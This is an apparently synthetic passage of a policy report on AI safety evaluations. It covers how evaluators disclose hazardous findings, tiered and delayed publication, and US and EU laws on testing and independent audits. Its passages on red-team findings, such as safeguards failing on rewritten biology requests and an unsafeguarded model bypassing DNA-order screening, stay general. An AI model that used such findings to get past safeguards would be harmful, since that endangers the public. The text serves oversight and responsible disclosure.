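The guidance makes exceptions for data containing hazardous facts, for what evaluators learn from attacking a model's safeguards, and for test items that developers might train on. Public descriptions of an attack should be too general for anyone to work out the technique from them. Withholding the test items protects the test rather than the public.

The exceptions don't cover trade secrets, so a developer that wants to remove them needs another justification. The minimum list also doesn't include a statement that the evaluator has withheld something, so a report could contain all five items and still leave readers unaware that the most serious finding is missing.

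The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies, has not settled how much evaluators should disclose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but lists what to share as an open question. The network's best-practice document, completed in July 2026, says evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and which methods they used to get around them. It has no rule on withholding hazardous findings, and it doesn't cover safeguard testing itself, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results.

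An evaluator can follow both documents by recording its attack methods in a private log. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the Canadian guidance as a case for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". That guidance is one member's contribution, and the ten members have not all agreed to it as a rule.

### Different versions for different readers

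The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, proposes three tiers of disclosure for biology tests. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings, the limitations and an example question without its dangerous details. A trusted network of government agencies, selected researchers and other developers would also get the full threat models and detailed methods. Only those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency, would learn about specific exploitable weaknesses.

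Experts disagree most about whether to publish elicitation methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Many of the experts that the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish such methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. Readers can't interpret a low score without knowing how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the capability. The forum's compromise is to publish the hours spent and the general approach, such as whether the model had tools, which would tell readers a lot without helping attackers much.

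The forum also lets the amount of detail depend on the result. Some experts want more openness when an evaluator claims that a model can't do something dangerous, because others need to check the claim and there is less to hide. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

If an evaluator withholds details when it finds a serious weakness, the omission itself becomes a clue for attackers. Suppose 20 of an evaluator's 100 tests find a serious weakness. The evaluator withholds details from those 20 reports, and from eight others for unrelated reasons. An attacker who sees a report with missing details can infer a 71% chance of a serious weakness (20 out of 28). The evaluator can avoid this by deciding before the test how much detail to publish and keeping to that decision whatever the result, though it then has to publish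 less about harmless models.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme for independent verification organizations, the state-approved private evaluators:

- The company under evaluation and the body that oversees the evaluators receive the same full report. If the company has to correct something, the relevant regulator or court gets it too.
- Other evaluators who help settle a dispute see the parts that concern it.
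- A business that uses the model learns how it performs in that business, without the developer's secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

The company couldn't easily play down a bad result, because the oversight body would have the same evidence. But Kalkar and colleagues designed these tiers to protect proprietary information, so the tiers would need changes for hazardous findings. A court deciding whether a company acted negligently may not need the exact prompt that defeated a safeguard. The full report could also reveal too much to the developer. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores so that they can't improve a model on particular tasks.

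*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer can leave hazardous details out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then know that somebody outside the company has seen the evidence. The statement is useful only if the independent body is free to disagree publicly with the developer.

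### Publishing after a delay

In software security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer first and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix each one. Without a deadline, the manufacturer could leave the flaw in place for as long as the researchers stayed silent.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests something similar for AI. Evaluators could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. By then, most customers might have moved to a newer model.

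Delaying publication works best when the faulty safeguard is on a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once. If the same attack works on other companies' models, the evaluator has to warn those companies too and give them time to respond. A delay helps less if people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't recall their copies.

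Dangerous biological knowledge is harder still to handle. Even after a developer stops its model from giving a hazardous answer, that answer would help an attacker who read it in a report. When the deadline arrives, the evaluator can safely publish how serious the fault was and how long the repair took, while keeping the answer private.

### What evaluators, developers and governments publish

In its 2026 report on biology tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside evaluator SecureBio gives exact scores, such as 68% on a test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored about nine percentage points lower. SecureBio also discloses that a version without safeguards reliably got past one commercial system for screening DNA orders, while the version with safeguards refused the task. In its public summary, SecureBio says the method was already known and would be inconvenient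 in practice, but doesn't name the method or the system. Readers can therefore judge roughly how serious the finding is without learning how to repeat it.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers biological knowledge and the ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and concludes that Meta's model did no better than openly available models with similar abilities. This comparison reveals little to an attacker, and it is relevant to the release decision because releasing a model adds less danger if people can already download similar ones. But it doesn't show whether those other models are safe.

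Comparing models can be riskier in cybersecurity. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* groups success rates by difficulty and notes that GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws. That comparison makes the new model less alarming than it might seem, but an attacker also learns from it that the older model may be good enough.

Governments are the hardest to assess because they keep many of their results and methods private. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about malicious actors, the obstacles they face, and AI safety assessments for biological weapons is confidential. Hurel and colleagues add that national bodies discuss their testing methods but don't always share them.

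Governments sometimes have a better reason for secrecy than other evaluators, because they may know which step a particular group of attackers can't complete. Announcing that a model can do that step would help the group and reveal what the government knows about it. This is a reason to withhold particular findings, but in June 2026 American officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments altogether. Six months earlier, CAISI had hosted the meeting that led to the network's consensus on transparency, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

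### One finding, five versions

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends 200 dangerous biology requests to a model that runs on its developer's computers. The model's safeguards fail on six. When the evaluator rewrites the requests in a certain style, the safeguards fail on 60, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. The table combines the ideas above into one possible way to share this finding.

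| Audience | Before the repair | After the repair or the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The technique, the failed requests and the model's answers | The results of a retest |
| Oversight body | The same, with the developer's response | The same retest results |
| Other approved evaluators | The general type of weakness, so that they can check other models | The technique, if other developers have had time to respond |
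| Businesses that use the model | A warning and temporary precautions | Whether the repair works in their product |
| Public | The other results, and a statement that the evaluator has withheld a safety finding until a set date | The failure rates before and after, and how long the repair took |

The evaluator still has to decide whether to name the model in the first public statement. The Frontier Model Forum gives inconsistent advice. In one passage it favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside experts can help, but in another it advises against naming a model if its weakness could significantly increase biological risks.

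### How much more should evaluators publish?

The best argument for restraint is that nobody can take back a published technique. An expert evaluator may spend weeks finding it, and a report could save an attacker that work. Most people couldn't judge the technique anyway, so they lose little if a trusted specialist examines it for them. Details that look harmless alone may also be dangerous together, and the evaluator can't always foresee this.

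The best argument for fuller publication is that secrecy may hinder defenders and critics more than attackers, who can often experiment with the model themselves. McCaslin and colleagues argue that published results give governments and others time to prepare defences. Publication is especially important before a company releases a model for download, because the company often can't undo the release. McCaslin and colleagues also cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A small group of trusted reviewers can also miss a problem that a wider group would notice.

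Whether to disclose a detail depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps readers. A working attack usually helps attackers far more than readers, so the case for withholding it is strong. The case for withholding a failure rate is much weaker, especially after the flaw is fixed. Evaluators could also publish more of the details that don't help attackers at all. *Audit Cards* found that most evaluation reports omitted important context such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

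## What does the law require to be tested and disclosed?

The European Union requires developers to test their most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. American states mostly require developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their own tests. Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company followed the law and its own policy, but won't necessarily test a model. Federal proposals would require outside assessments twice a year, but none had become law by October 2026.

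### Testing under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to withdraw a model. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

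The Act lets developers do the testing themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. MINT notes that signatories must ensure that these evaluators get adequate access, information and time.

A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as an earlier model that went through the full process. It may also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, but couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

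The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and find none could matter a lot because the field is so small. A search might also fail because the developer offered poor terms, and officials would have to distinguish that from a real shortage.

After release, signatories to the EU's code of practice must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not train on the evaluators' test questions without permission. They must send the EU AI Office a full safety report on each model, but must publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce the risk. The code binds only companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

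### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. They can include all of this in a system card.

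Neither law lists tests that a developer has to run. The developer chooses its own methods and danger thresholds in its framework, and the law makes these formerly voluntary promises binding. This also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that said only that it "may consider" a test breaks no promise by skipping it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more precision. Under it, the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

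A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why.

Both states also require developers to submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover some of the harm that could arise before release, but only officials see them.

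Each state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. New York also makes large developers fund the office that oversees them. Earlier versions of the New York bill included third-party audits and higher penalties, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

### Annual audits in Illinois

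Illinois adopted much the same rules in July 2026 with SB 315, and added an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The law takes effect in January 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to have a framework or an audit until January 2028.

The audit works as follows under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

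1. The developer hires and pays an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of advanced models.
2. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes.
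3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. It also describes its methods, the information it reviewed, and any conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor verifies compliance, and a developer could comply while its model remained dangerous. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside biology tests "where appropriate", then decides they aren't appropriate for its new model. The auditor could criticise the developer's controls but might still have to conclude that the developer had complied. The law doesn't require the auditor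 to run a biology test itself.

The developer redacts the audit report, and even the state receives only the redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions don't give officials the power to demand them. In the EU, signatories of the code send the regulator their full reports.

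In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The state can penalise several violations separately. For a company that barely passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the EU, a company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Illinois law doesn't let officials block a release because of a bad audit.

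### Independent verification organizations

Kalkar and colleagues propose a limited role for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private evaluators approved by the state. Lawmakers would decide which systems need checking, a designation body would decide who is qualified to check them, and the IVO would decide only whether a particular system meets the criteria. Before testing, the IVO would record its question, its methods, the version of the system and the evidence it needs. If the company refused to provide some of that evidence, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. A finding would apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined, so someone would have to review it when the developer updated the model.

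California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, enacts part of this model. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the rules for designation. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the measurements and methods it uses
- has staff with enough technical expertise
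- manages conflicts of interest, and accepts no payment that depends on its findings
- is free from the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for its operations or management

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must cover misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.

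SB 813 creates designated verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them, and it explicitly allows developers to release models in California without an audit. The verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to publish what they found about any model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the law a voluntary framework.

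A developer might still hire an IVO to strengthen its defence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the standards that the state identifies is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an earlier version that offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Immunity would have given developers equally strong incentives to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier, and the final law reduces both.

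Connecticut approved a pilot in May 2026 that lets its Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations, Kalkar and colleagues report. These organizations would assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The pilot could show whether companies will pay for verification that the law doesn't require.

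### When is an auditor independent enough?

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest" or set a minimum amount, so a strict reading could stop Epoch AI, which holds some AI stocks, from auditing a company in which it owns even one share. The developer may pay for the audit, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results.

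It is less clear whether the Illinois rule would exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic. A court might treat their joint work to sell Claude as a financial interest, or might decide that the term covers only investments.

California's AB 1405, a companion to SB 813, has a broader independence test. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) prohibits an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be much harder to defend under that wording. From January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state. The term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so many tests of dangerous capabilities probably won't count.

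AB 1405 also stops auditors from evaluating their own work. If SecureBio helped a developer write a biology test, it couldn't then conduct a covered audit of that test. A person who had an important role in the subject of an audit while working for the company being audited must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company during an audit, but they can take one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year.

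AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to tell its client about any material gaps in its evidence or access. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report, which goes to the client. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

None of these tests settles whether the free computing METR receives compromises its independence. Under SB 813, the California agency would have to decide whether that computing makes METR operationally dependent on the companies it examines.

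### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Members of Congress have proposed compulsory verification by IVOs. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to have an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department verify every six months that they are reducing catastrophic risks. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also includes assessments twice a year by IVOs, which CAISI would license.

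The June draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without that protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt it. But lawsuits are also one of the few ways to punish an auditor for careless work. The draft would also override some state AI laws and give the power to license auditors to an institute that officials had told to stop publishing its own assessments.

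Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Evaluators rarely have evidence that strong. For instance, a high score on a laboratory troubleshooting test provides little evidence about when harm might occur.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is a voluntary pledge covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Courts cannot enforce it, but state laws prohibit developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that failed to appoint the auditor would not break those laws unless it also made a misleading statement, such as falsely claiming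 to have appointed one, which might.

### The enacted rules compared

The table covers enacted laws and the EU code. Dashes mark details that Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws doesn't give for Connecticut.

| Regime | Duty to test | Who may test or audit | Who pays | Publication | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The developer; signatories add outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The developer | Summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model |
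| California SB 53 (in force) | Only as the developer's framework provides | The developer and anyone it chooses | The developer | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only as the developer's framework provides | The developer and anyone it chooses | The developer, which also shares the state's costs | Framework; summaries of risk assessments | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
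| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; audits from 2028) | As the framework provides, plus an annual compliance audit | For the audit, a competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The developer, which also shares the state's costs | Framework; summaries of risk assessments; audit summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 (designation rules by 2028) | None | IVOs that the state designates | The assessed company may pay | The state's criteria; no duty to publish findings | The IVO can lose its designation |
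| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | None | Registered auditors, for covered audits | The client may pay | The auditor's registration details; no duty to publish findings | Removal from the register; referral to the attorney general |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | None | Up to five approved IVOs | — | — | — |

### Would compulsory outside evaluation help?

Supporters of a mandate argue that it would give evaluators steady work and stop developers from excluding them. At present, a developer can stop inviting evaluators. From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law will have to hire an auditor every year and give it the material it needs. An auditor with guaranteed demand can justify training staff and building secure facilities.

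The demand for audits may be small, though. If ten companies meet both the computing and revenue thresholds, Illinois will require ten audits a year, and the twice-yearly federal assessments would total only 20. Only the auditor that the developer hires has the right of access, so it won't help METR or SecureBio test a model before release under a separate agreement.

The Illinois law also doesn't protect a strict auditor from losing its client to a lenient one. Miles Brundage, whose organisation AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT. Illinois didn't adopt such a rule, so its developers will both choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a pooled fund would fix this, but the legislature would have to create that system.

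Critics worry that mandates favour large companies, because the cost of an audit doesn't rise in proportion to revenue. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.025% for one earning $20 billion. The revenue threshold spares the smallest developers this cost, but it could discourage companies just below the threshold from growing.

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists encouraged states to create a "de facto" national standard by passing similar laws. This lobbying is only weak evidence that the laws entrench the largest firms. Large developers may want rules they can easily afford, but small companies also save money from following one set of rules in several states.

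Entrenchment may be a bigger problem among auditors. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the state's rules on independence. Other auditors must meet the new rules directly and pay a registration fee. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and only 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. Many more may register, since the law covers compliance audits for any AI system, not only the most advanced models. But even a lower fee would be a much heavier burden for a nonprofit that does one or two audits a year than for a large consultancy.

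The objection that legal mandates reward box-ticking is strongest where developers write their own rules. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak framework, and the company can advertise a clean audit. Illinois reduces this risk by requiring auditors to assess internal controls in detail and developers to publicly explain any material change to their frameworks, but neither provision sets a minimum standard for the framework. A legislature could address this by requiring particular tests, as long as it also specified how hard evaluators must try to draw out the model's abilities.

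That would make the state of the science more important. According to a Citizen Portal summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. The objection has some merit in Illinois too, where auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards that barely exist for AI. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing exactly what the scores imply about danger. The lack of standards is a much stronger argument against having an auditor certify that a model is safe.

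Kalkar and colleagues would give evaluators proficiency tests, like those that forensic laboratories use, and let an IVO conclude that it has too little evidence to judge. A company then couldn't pass by withholding information. Their proposal seems better than waiting until the science is settled, because evaluators improve their methods partly by doing evaluations. But it works only if the law attaches some consequence to an inconclusive result.

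They also complain that the laws focus too narrowly on catastrophes. In Illinois and New York, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving specified kinds of harm. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to examine everyday uses of AI too, such as screening job applicants. Companies that buy such systems need better evidence about them, but they can already commission some of that testing for their own benefit, while most victims of a catastrophe can't. That is a good reason for compulsory evaluation to start with catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify ignoring discrimination against applicants, who don't choose the software that screens them.
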